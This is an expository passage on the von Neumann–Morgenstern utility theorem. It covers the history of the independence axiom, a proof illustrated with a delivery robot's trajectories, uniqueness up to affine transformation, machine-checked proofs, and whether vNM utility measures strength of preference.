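No edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* lists independence among its axioms. The book includes a weaker condition, that a mixture of a better and a worse alternative ranks between the two. According to Fishburn and Wakker, the omission caused great confusion, because expected utility implies independence and readers could not see where the book had assumed it.

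Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed the indifference form of independence in how they treated utilities. They used "utility" for an abstract object that all equally good lotteries share, which can be read as the class of those lotteries. They then mixed these objects with one another. Mixing two classes makes sense only if the result doesn't depend on which lottery we take from each class. For example, if b ∼ 0.8a + 0.2d, both lotteries belong to one class, so mixing either of them with d in equal parts must lead to the same class.

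Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared their step with the addition of masses. Fishburn and Wakker reply that the comparison hides an assumption. We can add masses because experiments have established that replacing an object with another of equal mass leaves the total mass unchanged. Nothing similar guarantees that replacing a lottery in a mixture with an equally preferred one leaves the mixture equally preferred. If the designer who dislikes variance subtracts 5/18 of the variance instead of a quarter, "stairs" and "ramp" both have the value 2. When each is mixed equally with d, "stairs" gives 0.6 and "ramp" about 0.72, so this designer's indifference classes can't be mixed.

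Norman Dalkey explained the point in a 1949 paper that went largely unnoticed. The first published statements of independence appeared together in a 1950 issue of *Econometrica*. Marschak (1950), in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility*, added independence as a fourth postulate of rational choice and concluded that a rational person maximises the expectation of a measurable utility. John Nash included the condition in his paper on bargaining. Both used the indifference form, and neither claimed to have discovered the condition. Bleichrodt, Li and colleagues (2016) conclude from letters and personal communications that Marschak's version grew out of conversations with colleagues at the Cowles Commission, an economics research institute, and that Nash probably found his alone.

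Many later writers credited Paul Samuelson with the independence axiom, and his paper *Probability, Utility, and the Independence Axiom* (1952) became the best known of the early discussions. According to Fishburn and Wakker, Samuelson recalled that Marschak first pointed the axiom out to him in 1950. Because it rests on Samuelson's own recollection, their account is more convincing than HET Website's *The Early Debates*, which says that he proposed the axiom independently of Marschak. Samuelson hesitated to accept the axiom until he considered that the branches of a lottery are mutually exclusive. Also in 1950, he persuaded the statistician Leonard Savage that the book's weaker condition could not replace independence. Savage and Milton Friedman had claimed in 1948 that it could.

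Edmond Malinvaud was the first to publish the explanation of the missing axiom, in *Note on von Neumann-Morgenstern's Strong Independence Axiom* (1952). Bleichrodt and colleagues say the original theory was incomplete, while Fishburn and Wakker call its mathematics correct. Both are right, because the theorem holds for the abstract utilities, but applying it to an agent's choices between lotteries requires independence as a further assumption.

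In 1953, Israel Herstein and John Milnor weakened the independence axiom. They required its indifference form only for 50–50 mixtures and assumed the closed-set version of continuity. Repeated halving extends the condition to quarters, eighths and so on, and continuity extends it to the proportions in between.

N. E. Jensen's 1967 version combines the strict form with the Archimedean axiom, and Fishburn and Wakker describe it as the most popular today. Jensen did not need to assume the indifference form, because he could prove it. Suppose L ∼ M and N is worse than both, but pM + (1−p)N is strictly better than pL + (1−p)N. By the Archimedean axiom, we can replace M with a mixture M′ of M and N and still have pM′ + (1−p)N ≻ pL + (1−p)N. But M′ is strictly worse than M, and so than L, so the strict form gives the opposite ranking, which is a contradiction. Similar arguments cover the cases where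 N is better than L and M or equally good.

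## How do the axioms produce a utility function, and why is it unique up to a positive affine transformation?

Suppose the designer's preferences obey all four axioms. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem then supplies the numbers that a mere ranking of trajectories lacks. It concerns lotteries that give positive probability to only finitely many trajectories, and it has two parts:

- Existence: the preferences obey completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity exactly when they have a vNM utility, a function u on trajectories whose expected value ranks lotteries as the agent does.
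- Uniqueness: if v is another such function, there are numbers α > 0 and β with v(τ) = α·u(τ) + β for every trajectory τ.

The proof compares every lottery with gambles between the best trajectory and the worst. For the robot, these are a, an on-time arrival by the stairs, and d, a fall. The standard lottery with weight p is S(p) = pa + (1−p)d. The utility of a lottery L is the weight p at which S(p) is exactly as good as L. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that proofs of the theorem construct the utility in this way.

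### More weight on the better trajectory is better

Suppose for now that there are finitely many trajectories. By completeness and transitivity, some trajectory a is at least as good as all the others, and some trajectory d is no better than any other. Peterson, in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, points out that, by independence, a and d are also the best and worst of all lotteries. The argument replaces the trajectories in a lottery with a, one at a time. For example, "Stairs only if dry" is 0.7a + 0.3c. Since a ≿ c, independence implies that 0.7a + 0.3a, which is just a, is at least as good as 0.7a + 0.3c. With more trajectories, each replacement gives a lottery at least as good as the one before, so by transitivity a is at least as good as the original lottery. The same argument with d shows that every lottery is at least as good as d.

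If a ∼ d, the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, and any constant u will do. From here on, let a ≻ d.

We can now show that S(q) ≻ S(p) whenever q is greater than p. Mix a with d, and d with d, giving weight q to the first member of each pair. The results are S(q) and d, so independence implies S(q) ≻ d for every q above 0. Next, S(p) is itself a mixture of S(q) and d:

S(p) = (p/q)·S(q) + (1 − p/q)·d,

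because its chance of a is (p/q)·q = p. For example, S(0.6) is two parts S(0.9) and one part d. If we replace the d in this mixture by the better lottery S(q), independence makes the mixture better. But the new mixture consists entirely of S(q), so S(q) ≻ S(p).

### One weight for every lottery

Every lottery L lies between a and d, so by continuity some standard lottery is exactly as good as L. There is only one, because two standard lotteries with different weights that were both exactly as good as L would be equally good by transitivity, and we have just seen that the one with the higher weight is better. Let U(L) be the weight of the standard lottery exactly as good as L. Then U(a) = 1, U(d) = 0, and the utility of any standard lottery is its own weight.

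These weights rank lotteries correctly. Each lottery is exactly as good as its standard lottery, so by transitivity L ≿ M holds exactly when S(U(L)) ≿ S(U(M)). A standard lottery with a higher weight is better, so this holds exactly when U(L) ≥ U(M).

So far U is only an ordinal utility on lotteries, and some agents who break independence have one too. One example is the designer from the last section, who subtracts a quarter of the variance from the expected score. This designer values S(p) at 0.75p + 2.25p², which rises with p, and values every lottery between d and a. Each lottery therefore has exactly one matching weight, which is 0.8 for "stairs" and about 0.791 for "ramp". But the weight of a mixture need not be the average of its parts' weights. A fair coin between "ramp" and a certain fall has a weight of about 0.434, while the average of 0.791 and 0 is about 0.395.

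### Why the weights average

Independence rules this out. Let x = U(L) and y = U(M). Because L ∼ S(x), independence lets us replace L by S(x) inside a mixture without making the mixture better or worse. The same goes for M and S(y). So

pL + (1−p)M ∼ pS(x) + (1−p)M ∼ pS(x) + (1−p)S(y).

The last lottery can only yield a or d, and its chance of a is px + (1−p)y. It is therefore a standard lottery, and its weight is the utility of the original mixture:

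U(pL + (1−p)M) = p·U(L) + (1−p)·U(M).

Functions with this property are called linear. The step relies on the reduction of compound lotteries, because it treats a gamble between two standard lotteries as a single standard lottery.

Now let u(τ) be the utility of the lottery that yields τ for certain. To find the utility of any other lottery, remove its trajectories one at a time. If the robot tosses a fair coin between "stairs" and "ramp", the result is 0.4a + 0.5b + 0.1d. Taking out b leaves 0.8a + 0.2d with probability one half, so

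U(0.4a + 0.5b + 0.1d) = 0.5·u(b) + 0.5·U(0.8a + 0.2d) = 0.5·u(b) + 0.4·u(a) + 0.1·u(d).

Each removal leaves a lottery with one fewer trajectory. After finitely many removals, only single trajectories are left, and U(L) is the sum of L(τ)·u(τ), which is the expected utility of L.

### The robot's utilities

Suppose the designer finds b exactly as good as 0.9a + 0.1d, and c exactly as good as 0.6a + 0.4d. A late delivery is then as good as taking stairs on which the robot falls one time in ten, and leaving the parcel at the depot is as good as taking stairs on which it falls four times in ten. The utilities of a, b, c and d are 1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0, and the policies score as follows:

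- "Stairs": 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80
- "Ramp": 0.90
- "Stairs only if dry": 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88

The designer should choose "ramp". We can check the third score by replacing c with the standard lottery that matches it. This turns 0.7a + 0.3c into 0.7a + 0.3(0.6a + 0.4d), or 0.88a + 0.12d. The designer is now choosing among three probabilities of an on-time delivery, with a fall as the only other outcome.

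Two judgments about b and c were enough to rank these policies and every other lottery over the four trajectories. If the caretaker puts grit on the wet stairs, the designer needs no new judgments. "Stairs" becomes better than "ramp" once its overall chance of a fall is below 0.1, so the chance of falling on wet stairs has to drop from 2/3 to below 1/3.

### When there is no best or worst trajectory

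The construction needs two fixed points, but they don't have to be the best and worst trajectories. Choose any two lotteries s ≻ r and set U(s) = 1 and U(r) = 0. A lottery between them gets the weight of the mixture of s and r that matches it, as before. For lotteries outside this range, continuity gives a match of another kind:

- If L is better than s, some mixture pL + (1−p)r is exactly as good as s. Linearity requires p·U(L) = 1, so U(L) = 1/p.
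- If L is worse than r, some mixture ps + (1−p)L is exactly as good as r. Linearity requires p + (1−p)·U(L) = 0, so U(L) = −p/(1−p).

Suppose a delivery can arrive after any number of minutes, and later is always worse. Let tₙ be arrival after n minutes, and give t₁ utility 1 and t₂ utility 0. If the designer finds t₂ exactly as good as an even chance of t₁ or t₃, then t₃ has utility −1. If each further minute is as bad as the one before, tₙ has utility 2 − n, so there is no lowest utility.

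We still have to check that these values rank lotteries correctly and that the value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts. In any finite group of lotteries that includes s and r, the best and worst can serve as a and d, and the earlier proof gives a linear utility for every lottery between them. By independence, mixtures of lotteries in this range stay in it. We then rescale this utility so that s has 1 and r has 0. Because the utility is linear, it must take the values above, so any two groups agree on the lotteries they share. HET Website presents the same argument as a series of widening intervals. Any two lotteries and their mixtures fit inside one such interval, so the proof holds for all lotteries.

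### The converse

If some u represents the preferences by expected utility, all four axioms follow. We have already seen why completeness, transitivity and independence do. For continuity, suppose U(L) ≥ U(M) ≥ U(N). If U(L) and U(N) differ, the mixture pL + (1−p)N ties with M at

p = [U(M) − U(N)] / [U(L) − U(N)],

which lies between 0 and 1. If U(L) and U(N) are equal, every p works.

A ranking therefore satisfies the axioms if and only if it can be represented by expected utility. None of the rankings in the last section that break a single axiom has a vNM utility.

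### Why the utility is unique up to an affine transformation

The values 1 for a and 0 for d were a free choice. Suppose v also represents the designer's preferences by expected utility, and let v(a) and v(d) be any two numbers with v(a) > v(d). Each trajectory τ is exactly as good as the standard lottery with weight u(τ), so the two must have the same expected value under v:

v(τ) = u(τ)·v(a) + [1 − u(τ)]·v(d) = [v(a) − v(d)]·u(τ) + v(d).

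So v(τ) = α·u(τ) + β, where α = v(a) − v(d) and β = v(d). Once we choose v(a) and v(d), the agent's preferences determine all the other values.

Conversely, αu + β is a valid utility for every α > 0 and every β. Because the probabilities in a lottery add up to 1, replacing u with αu + β changes each expected utility U(L) to αU(L) + β, which preserves the order. For example, with 100u − 50, the four trajectories have the values 50, 40, 10 and −50. "Stairs" then scores 30, "ramp" 40 and "stairs only if dry" 38, so the ranking is unchanged. The fall's utility is now negative only because of where we put zero.

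A designer who fixed the scale with b and c instead of a and d would also get an affine transformation of the same utility. Setting b to 1 and c to 0 gives a the value 4/3 and d the value −2, so the new utility is (10/3)u − 2.

Denti (2015), in *Expected Utility*, proves uniqueness for two linear utilities U and V without fixing the endpoints of either. If x ≻ y, then V = αU + β with

α = [V(x) − V(y)] / [U(x) − U(y)] and β = V(y) − α·U(y).

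If an agent prefers x to y, the utilities of x and y determine the utility of every other lottery. A lottery ranked between x and y has the same utility as the mixture of x and y that the agent considers equally good. For a lottery z better than x, the agent is indifferent between x and some mixture of z and y, and this determines the utility of z. For a lottery z worse than y, the same argument uses the mixture of x and z that is as good as y. If the agent is indifferent between all lotteries, every utility function is constant, so any two differ by a constant.

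Denti adds a related result about two agents who both obey the axioms. Suppose that whenever the first agent finds a lottery L at least as good as a lottery M, so does the second. Then the second agent either has the same preferences as the first or is indifferent between all lotteries.

Suppose a caretaker tries to follow the designer and keeps all the designer's ties, but doesn't mind whether the parcel is late, so a ∼ b for him. The designer is indifferent between b and 0.9a + 0.1d, so the caretaker must be too. If a and b both have utility 1 for him, then 1 = 0.9 + 0.1·u(d), so u(d) = 1 and he must find destroying the parcel as good as delivering it. An agent that treats some of the designer's strict preferences as ties, and otherwise agrees, can therefore have a vNM utility only if it treats everything as a tie.

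### Two ways to cube a utility

An ordinal utility allows any strictly increasing transformation, but a vNM utility does not. Cubing the robot's utilities keeps the trajectories in order and reverses the ranking of the policies:

| Utility | a | b | c | d | "Stairs" | "Ramp" | "Stairs only if dry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 100u − 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 | −50 | 30 | 40 | 38 |
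| u³ | 1 | 0.729 | 0.216 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.729 | 0.765 |

The cubes are a vNM utility for a different designer. This designer finds a late delivery only as good as a 72.9% chance of a and a 27.1% chance of d, and so is more willing to risk the stairs.

If we instead cube the expected utilities after computing them, the ranking stays the same. The policies score 0.512, 0.729 and about 0.681, so "ramp" is still best, followed by "stairs only if dry". Any strictly increasing function of expected utility ranks lotteries correctly, but the new scores are no longer averages of the transformed trajectory utilities. "Stairs only if dry" scores about 0.681, while the average of the cubed utilities of its trajectories is 0.765.

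Which functions f keep the averaging property? The standard lottery S(p) has utility p, and its only trajectories have utilities 1 and 0. If f of its utility is to be the average of f of theirs, then

f(p) = p·f(1) + (1−p)·f(0) for every p,

and the graph of f is a straight line. So we may apply any strictly increasing function to the expected utility of whole lotteries, but only a positive affine one to u if we want to go on ranking lotteries by its expectation. HET Website's statement of the theorem overlooks this distinction. It calls every function that represents the preferences over lotteries a positive linear transformation of U, which the cube of expected utility disproves. Its proof does assume that the second function is linear, and with that condition the result is correct.

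### Infinitely many possible trajectories

The theorem holds for any number of trajectories, even a continuum, as long as each lottery has finitely many possible trajectories. On a continuum of runs, no utility function represents the ranking of the designer who compares runs by safety and then by speed. Since the axioms apply to preferences between lotteries, the theorem implies that no way of extending this ranking to lotteries can obey all four.

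The situation is different when a single lottery has infinitely many possible trajectories. Suppose the office door sticks, and each minute the robot has an even chance of pushing it open. It gets in after n minutes with probability 1/2ⁿ, so no finite list covers every possible trajectory.

Much of the proof still works. Until we removed trajectories one at a time, we only needed to be able to mix the things that the agent ranks. The 1953 theorem of Herstein and Milnor makes this general. It applies to any mixture space, which is a set with an operation that combines two members x and y in any proportion p, subject to three rules:

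- A mixture with all its weight on x is x.
- The order in which we name the two members doesn't matter.
- Mixing px + (1−p)y with y again, with weight q on the first, gives the mixture with weight qp on x.

If preferences over a mixture space obey the axioms, a linear utility represents them. Lotteries with infinitely many possible trajectories form a mixture space, so a linear utility also represents preferences over them that obey the axioms. However, it need not be an expected utility, because removing trajectories from such a lottery one by one never ends.

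An agent can obey all four axioms and still have a preference that expected utility cannot represent. Suppose we include only lotteries over arrival times for which 2ⁿ times the probability of tₙ approaches a limit as n grows, and the agent prefers lotteries with higher limits. The limit of a mixture is the mixture of the limits, so this utility is linear and the agent obeys the axioms. The limit is 0 for every lottery with finitely many possible times, so the agent finds all arrival times equally good. But the limit is 1 for the sticking door, so the agent strictly prefers it to t₁. Expected utility cannot represent this preference because u would have to be the same for every arrival time, which would give the sticking door and t₁ the same expected utility.

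HET Website therefore says that the Archimedean axiom has to be strengthened or supplemented for such lotteries. One natural addition is that L ≿ M if every trajectory L might yield is at least as good as M, and M ≿ L if every one is at most as good. This addition is enough when there is a best trajectory, with utility 1, and a worst, with utility 0. If we remove the first n trajectories from L, the lottery over the rest has a utility between 0 and 1, so U(L) differs from the sum of the first n terms by at most the total probability of the rest. That probability shrinks to zero as n grows, so U(L) is the full infinite sum.

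If utility is unbounded, the sum can be infinite. Suppose trajectories τ₁, τ₂, τ₃ and so on have utilities 2, 4, 8 and so on, and a lottery L yields τₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ. Each term adds 1 to the sum. By the added axiom, what remains after n terms has positive utility, so U(L) would have to be greater than every n, which is impossible for a real number. Setting U(L) to infinity would violate continuity. If trajectory M is better than trajectory N, any mixture of L and N with a positive probability of L would have infinite utility and so be better than M, while N alone is worse. No mixture would then be exactly as good as M, as continuity requires.

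An agent that obeys these axioms for all infinite lotteries must therefore have a bounded utility function. This excludes Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, which solves the St. Petersburg paradox only for prizes that grow slowly enough. If the casino pays e to the power 2ⁿ ducats when the first heads comes on toss n, the expected logarithm of the prize is infinite.

The alternative is to keep an unbounded utility and leave out the lotteries for which it has no finite expectation. The sticking door has an expected delay of two minutes, so with the utility 2 − n for arrival after n minutes, its expected utility is 0 and it can be kept. But if the chance of a delay of n minutes is proportional to 1/n², the expected delay is infinite and the lottery has to be left out.

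A run that never ends raises a separate problem, because it is a single infinitely long trajectory, not a lottery over infinitely many trajectories. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, whose outcomes are finite trajectories, define the utility of an endless run as the limit of the utilities of its first T steps. This limit may not exist. For example, the utility could alternate between 0 and 1 as the run gets longer, and then some policies can't be compared. Counting endless runs as outcomes avoids the limit, because their utilities then come from the agent's preferences, like those of any other trajectory.

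### Machine-checked proofs

In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) proves the theorem for a finite set of outcomes in the proof assistant Lean 4, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated definitions and assumptions by fixed rules of logic. The proof follows the same route as above, from monotonicity to a unique matching weight and then to expected utility. Li also proves that the utility is unique up to a positive affine transformation, and that the two-way form of independence is equivalent to the strict and indifference forms together. Li leaves infinite sets of outcomes for future work.

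The continuity axiom in Li's paper is too strong. Whenever L ≿ M ≿ N and L ≻ N, it requires one mixture of L and N to be strictly better than M and another to be strictly worse. But M can be L itself. For the robot, some gamble between a and d would then have to be strictly better than getting a for certain, whereas Li proves from independence that a is strictly better than every such gamble. No agent with even one strict preference can satisfy both axioms, so the existence theorem as printed applies only to agents who are indifferent between all lotteries. The printed Lean code for the axiom has the same fault. Requiring L ≻ M ≻ N, as the Archimedean axiom does, would remove it.

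Li also describes an executable procedure for finding an agent's utilities from its preferences, but the printed code for the procedure's central function is a placeholder that assigns 0 to every outcome.

Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, gave a sounder check of the existence part several years earlier, proving the theorem for finitely many outcomes in another proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL. The current version, Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, uses the exact-tie form of continuity and brings in each assumption only when needed. Completeness, transitivity and independence are enough to show that more weight on the better lottery is better. Finiteness then provides a best and a worst outcome, and continuity is used last to find the matching weight. This version also proves that multiplying a utility by a positive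 number leaves it valid, but it does not list the full uniqueness theorem.

Parsert and Kaliszyk also prove the converse, that every preference with an expected utility obeys the axioms. This guards against the fault in Li's version, because the converse is false for axioms that exclude every strict preference. Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026) later used Lean to study a different kind of utility, which adds up contributions from separate components of an option. In *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, they stress that a theorem that passes a clean check can still have assumptions, but they are visible in its statement, where a reader can judge them. They found that one of their own conditions was too strong when they tried it on a simple example, and replaced it with a weaker one.

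## Does vNM utility measure how strongly one trajectory is preferred to another?

For the designer in the last section, an on-time delivery (a) has utility 1, a late one (b) 0.9, leaving the parcel at the depot (c) 0.6 and a fall (d) 0. The gap between b and c is 0.3, three times the gap of 0.1 between a and b. Does this mean that the designer's preference for b over c is three times as strong as the preference for a over b?

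Strength of preference here means how much better one outcome is than another, leaving risk aside. Before asking whether utility measures it, we need to know which statements about the numbers have any meaning. A statement has meaning if it is true under every utility that represents the preferences, or false under every one:

| Statement | Meaningful under ordinal utility? | Meaningful under vNM utility? |
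|---|---|---|
| "a is better than b" | Yes | Yes |
| "The gap a–c is larger than the gap a–b" | Yes | Yes |
| "The gap a–b is a third of the gap b–c" | No | Yes |
| "a is twice as good as b" | No | No |
| "a is worth more to me than to you" | No | No |

Replacing u with αu + β multiplies both gaps by α, while β cancels, so their ratio stays the same. Under V = 100u − 50, for example, the gaps are 10 and 30, and the ratio is still a third. u³ is also a valid ordinal utility, but its gaps are 0.271 and 0.513, so the ratio changes to about 0.53.

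Order alone settles some comparisons of utility differences. If b ranks between a and c, the difference between a and b is part of the difference between a and c, so it is smaller under every increasing transformation of the utility function. Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal Utility Differences*, argues that we should give up the common claim, at least in its usual form, that ordinal utility leaves differences undefined.

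Whether a is "twice as good" as b depends on where we put zero. The ratio of a's utility to b's is 1.11 under u, 1.25 under V and 2 under u − 0.8. We also can't compare utilities between people, because each person's preferences determine a separate utility with its own zero and unit. If we multiply your utility by 1,000, it still represents your preferences, but every gap in it is 1,000 times larger relative to mine.

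### Equal gaps without numbers

We can express the ratio of gaps as a preference. If the gap a–b is a third of the gap b–c, then b is three quarters of the way up from c to a, so

b ∼ ¾a + ¼c.

The designer finds a guaranteed late delivery (b) exactly as good as a lottery with a 75% chance of on-time delivery (a) and a 25% chance of no delivery (c). This follows from the designer's earlier judgments. If we replace c with 0.6a + 0.4d, the lottery 0.75a + 0.25c becomes 0.9a + 0.1d, which the designer had already judged exactly as good as b.

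For two gaps with no trajectory in common, we need two even mixtures. The equation u(a) − u(b) = u(c) − u(d) holds exactly when u(a) + u(d) = u(b) + u(c), which means that

½a + ½d ∼ ½b + ½c.

A fair coin decides the outcome of two lotteries. The first gives a on heads and d on tails, and the second gives b on heads and c on tails. Choosing the first over the second means moving up from b to a on heads and down from c to d on tails. "The gap from b to a equals the gap from d to c" means that the designer is indifferent between these lotteries. This designer prefers the second, because its expected utility is 0.75 and the first's is 0.5, so the gap from d to c is larger.

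Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves suggested this way of comparing preferences. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. To find out which preference is stronger, they proposed offering the person a choice between coffee and an even chance of tea or milk.

The numerical gaps still depend on the convention of ranking lotteries by expected value, so *Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) calls vNM utility only "relatively cardinal". Let g(τ) = exp(u(τ)), and rank lotteries by a weighted geometric mean, the product of g(τ)^L(τ) over all trajectories τ. This product equals exp(U(L)), so the ranking of lotteries stays the same. In terms of g, however, the gaps a–b and b–c are about 0.26 and 0.64, a ratio of 0.41, even though the designer is still indifferent between b and ¾a + ¼c. The question is therefore whether such indifferences are evidence of strength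 of preference.

### Attitudes to risk

Many economists of the 1950s thought that vNM utility does not measure strength of preference. In 1952, Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage treated the utility numbers as a convention for summarising and predicting choices under risk. William Baumol titled a 1958 article "The Cardinal Utility Which Is Ordinal" because he thought the numbers only served to predict how a person ranks lotteries. In a 1954 paper, which Moscati (2024), in *Ellsberg 1961*, traces to his undergraduate thesis, Daniel Ellsberg argued that older economists and von Neumann and Morgenstern had used the word "utility" for two different quantities. The older quantity is measured by comparing satisfactions and the newer one by observing choices between gambles, and the two need not agree.

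In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa listed common fallacies about utility. One is to think that people prefer a to b because a has the higher utility, when in fact we assign a the higher utility because they prefer it. Another is to think that, of two lotteries with the same expected utility, one should choose the less variable. For example, suppose b and ¾a + ¼c both have utility 0.9. Advising the designer to choose b because it is certain would count the risk twice, since the designer already took it into account in finding the two equally good. Now suppose the utility gap between c and d is larger than the gap between a and b. Luce and Raiffa also call it a fallacy to infer that the designer prefers the change from d to c over the change from b to a.

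Baccelli and Mongin accept this last point. They argue that a property of a utility function can mean only what the axioms behind it mean, and the vNM axioms concern the ranking of lotteries. The gaps between utilities therefore describe attitudes to risk, unless we add axioms that connect them with strength of preference.

### The case for strength of preference

The economist John Harsanyi disagreed. He argued that people take a serious risk for a prize only if it matters a lot to them compared with what they could lose. Their choices between lotteries therefore show how much the outcomes matter to them. He held that vNM utility measures only the value of outcomes, because the axioms exclude any value of the gambling itself, such as excitement or dread.

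This view is especially attractive when the outcomes are trajectories, which already include any excitement or dread that matters. In the coin example, heads and tails are equally likely, and by independence the designer evaluates the heads outcome without regard to the tails outcome. If the designer prefers ½b + ½c to ½a + ½d, the obvious explanation is that the step from d to c matters more than the step from b to a.

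One can also state the axioms in terms of gaps between outcomes, as *A unified derivation of classical subjective expected utility models through cardinal utility* (Wakker and Zank, 1999) does with a condition called tradeoff consistency. Suppose an agent finds "a on heads, M on tails" at least as good as "b on heads, N on tails". Then the improvement from b to a makes up for getting M instead of N. If the improvement from d to c does not make up for the same change, the first improvement counts for more. Tradeoff consistency requires that no other pair of bets reverses this comparison. Wakker and Zank show that independence and the usual ordering conditions imply tradeoff consistency, which they use to derive the vNM theorem.

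So agents who obey the axioms compare utility differences consistently across all their bets, which partly answers the objection that the axioms don't concern differences. But these comparisons all come from bets, so we need a separate measure of strength of preference to find out whether they match it.

### Comparing differences without risk

Vilfredo Pareto wrote in 1909 that a consumer can tell whether one change gives more satisfaction than another, but he thought such comparisons too imprecise for science. According to Baccelli and Mongin, Ragnar Frisch expressed them mathematically in the 1920s, and Oskar Lange claimed in 1934 that they would yield a cardinal utility. Lange's proof was unsound, but Franz Alt gave axioms and a correct proof in 1936. Roy Allen objected that people can make such comparisons only by introspection and cannot express them in their choices.

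Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, begin with two relations. One ranks alternatives, and the other compares the differences between pairs of alternatives. Their axioms include these:

- The comparisons of differences are complete and transitive.
- There is a midpoint between any two alternatives.
- Adjacent differences add up: if the parts of one difference are no larger than the corresponding parts of another, neither is the whole.
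- Finitely many copies of any difference, however small, are enough to cover any other.

To construct the utility, we choose one gap as the unit, halve it repeatedly, and measure any other gap by counting how many of the small steps fit into it. The result is unique up to a positive affine transformation, like vNM utility, but the construction doesn't use probabilities. It does need many alternatives, and the robot's four trajectories don't include a midpoint for every pair.

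One of the axioms treats the difference between x and y as the same size as that between y and x, so the theorem represents the sizes of changes but not their direction. Baccelli and Mongin point out that, read as a claim about preference, this axiom would make the agent indifferent between an improvement and its reverse. Later versions of the theory assume instead that reversing two changes reverses their ranking.

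Suppes and Winet suggest two ways that choices could reveal differences in utility without involving risk. First, they imagine giving a housewife a toaster and a waxer, and letting her exchange either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. She presumably chooses the exchange that improves her situation more. Second, they suggest comparing how much money or work people would give for each exchange.

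A designer with two robots could face the same kind of choice. One robot is about to deliver late (b) and the other is about to fall (d). The designer can get the first robot's parcel there on time (a) or keep the second robot safely at the depot (c), but not both. The choice is therefore between a together with d and b together with c. The coin toss offered the same pairs, but only one outcome from the chosen pair would happen.

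The choice measures the two gaps only if the value of one run doesn't depend on the other. If the parcels contain a left and a right shoe, destroying one makes delivering the other pointless. Suppes and Winet recognised this problem for appliances that complement or replace each other, and compared it to the problem that a utility of gambling poses for bets.

Baccelli and Mongin defend exchanges of this kind against Allen's objection. An experimenter may have to force people to choose between two changes for the worse, but Baccelli and Mongin see no reason to consider this stranger than the lotteries that experimenters routinely offer. They conclude that choices can reveal strength of preference when people choose between exchanges under certainty, but not when they choose between lotteries.

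### Why the two scales may differ

Let v be a scale that measures the designer's strength of preference. Both v and u rank the trajectories in the same order, so u = φ(v) for some strictly increasing function φ. The four axioms don't require φ to be a straight line. For example, u could be the square root of v:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference, v | 1 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0 |
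| vNM utility, u = √v | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

The step from c to b is larger than the step from d to c in strength of preference (0.45 against 0.36), but only half as large in vNM utility (0.3 against 0.6). This designer thinks that going from no delivery to a late one is a bigger improvement than going from a destroyed parcel to an undelivered one, yet prefers c for certain to an even chance of b or d. The designer's preferences between lotteries are the same as before, so they obey the axioms.

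James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin named this curvature relative risk attitude in 1982. An agent is relatively risk averse if u is a concave function of v, meaning that equal steps in v add less and less to u, and relatively risk neutral if φ is a straight line. For outcomes on a numerical scale, such as amounts of money x, economists usually measure risk aversion by −u″/u′. Since u(x) = φ(v(x)), this has two parts:

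−u″/u′ = −v″/v′ + v′ · (−φ″/φ′).

The first part measures how quickly additional money loses value for the agent. The second reflects the caution about risk that remains after accounting for strength of preference. Choices between lotteries reveal only the sum of the two.

An additional axiom could make the two scales agree. Under this axiom, for any trajectories a, b, c and d, if the preference for a over b is exactly as strong as that for c over d, the agent is indifferent between ½a + ½d and ½b + ½c. Then φ maps the midpoint of any two values of v to the midpoint of the corresponding values of u. If v takes every value in an interval, an increasing φ with this property must be a straight line. Someone who agrees with Harsanyi will find the axiom natural, but it does not follow from the other four axioms, so it needs its own defence.

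### An experiment with money

Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007) studied this question empirically in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*. They recruited 50 economics students in France, measured each student's utility for money in several ways, and excluded three who gave erratic answers.

The first method used bets with a one-in-three chance of the larger prize. For each student, they looked for the amount t₁ that would make these two bets equally good:

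- t₁ francs with probability 1/3, and otherwise 1,000 francs;
- 5,000 francs with probability 1/3, and otherwise 2,000 francs.

They then replaced 5,000 with t₁ to find t₂, and so on up to t₆. Each step makes up for the same loss, 1,000 francs instead of 2,000, so all the steps are equal in utility. The second method involved no risk. Students named the amount s₂ that they preferred to t₁ exactly as strongly as they preferred t₁ to 5,000 francs, and continued in the same way up to s₆. If we set the utility of 5,000 francs to 0 and that of t₆ to 1, the average amounts in francs are as follows:

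| Utility | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From bets | 5,000 | 8,048 | 11,002 | 14,244 | 18,023 | 22,165 | 26,810 |
| From strength of preference | 5,000 | 8,048 | 11,482 | 15,076 | 19,268 | 24,210 | 30,161 |

None of the differences between the two methods was statistically significant (p-values from 0.118 to 0.211), but this doesn't show that the scales are equal. The averages from strength judgments are higher at every step where they could differ, by 12% at the top. Answers varied so much between students that the test could easily have missed a difference of this size.

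Abdellaoui and colleagues also asked 34 of the students what certain amount would be as good as a given bet, to check that they had not answered both earlier kinds of question by the same rule of thumb. The answers fitted the other two scales when the chance of the larger prize was 1/3, but not when it was 2/3. On average, the students judged 13,329 francs for certain to be as good as a bet with a 2/3 chance of t₆ and a 1/3 chance of 5,000 francs. Under expected utility, this amount must have utility 2/3, but the first method assigns 2/3 to about 18,000 francs.

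Agreement with these last answers depended on a correction from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people actually choose. In this theory, people value a bet that gives x with probability p and a smaller gain y otherwise at

w(p)·U(x) + [1 − w(p)]·U(y),

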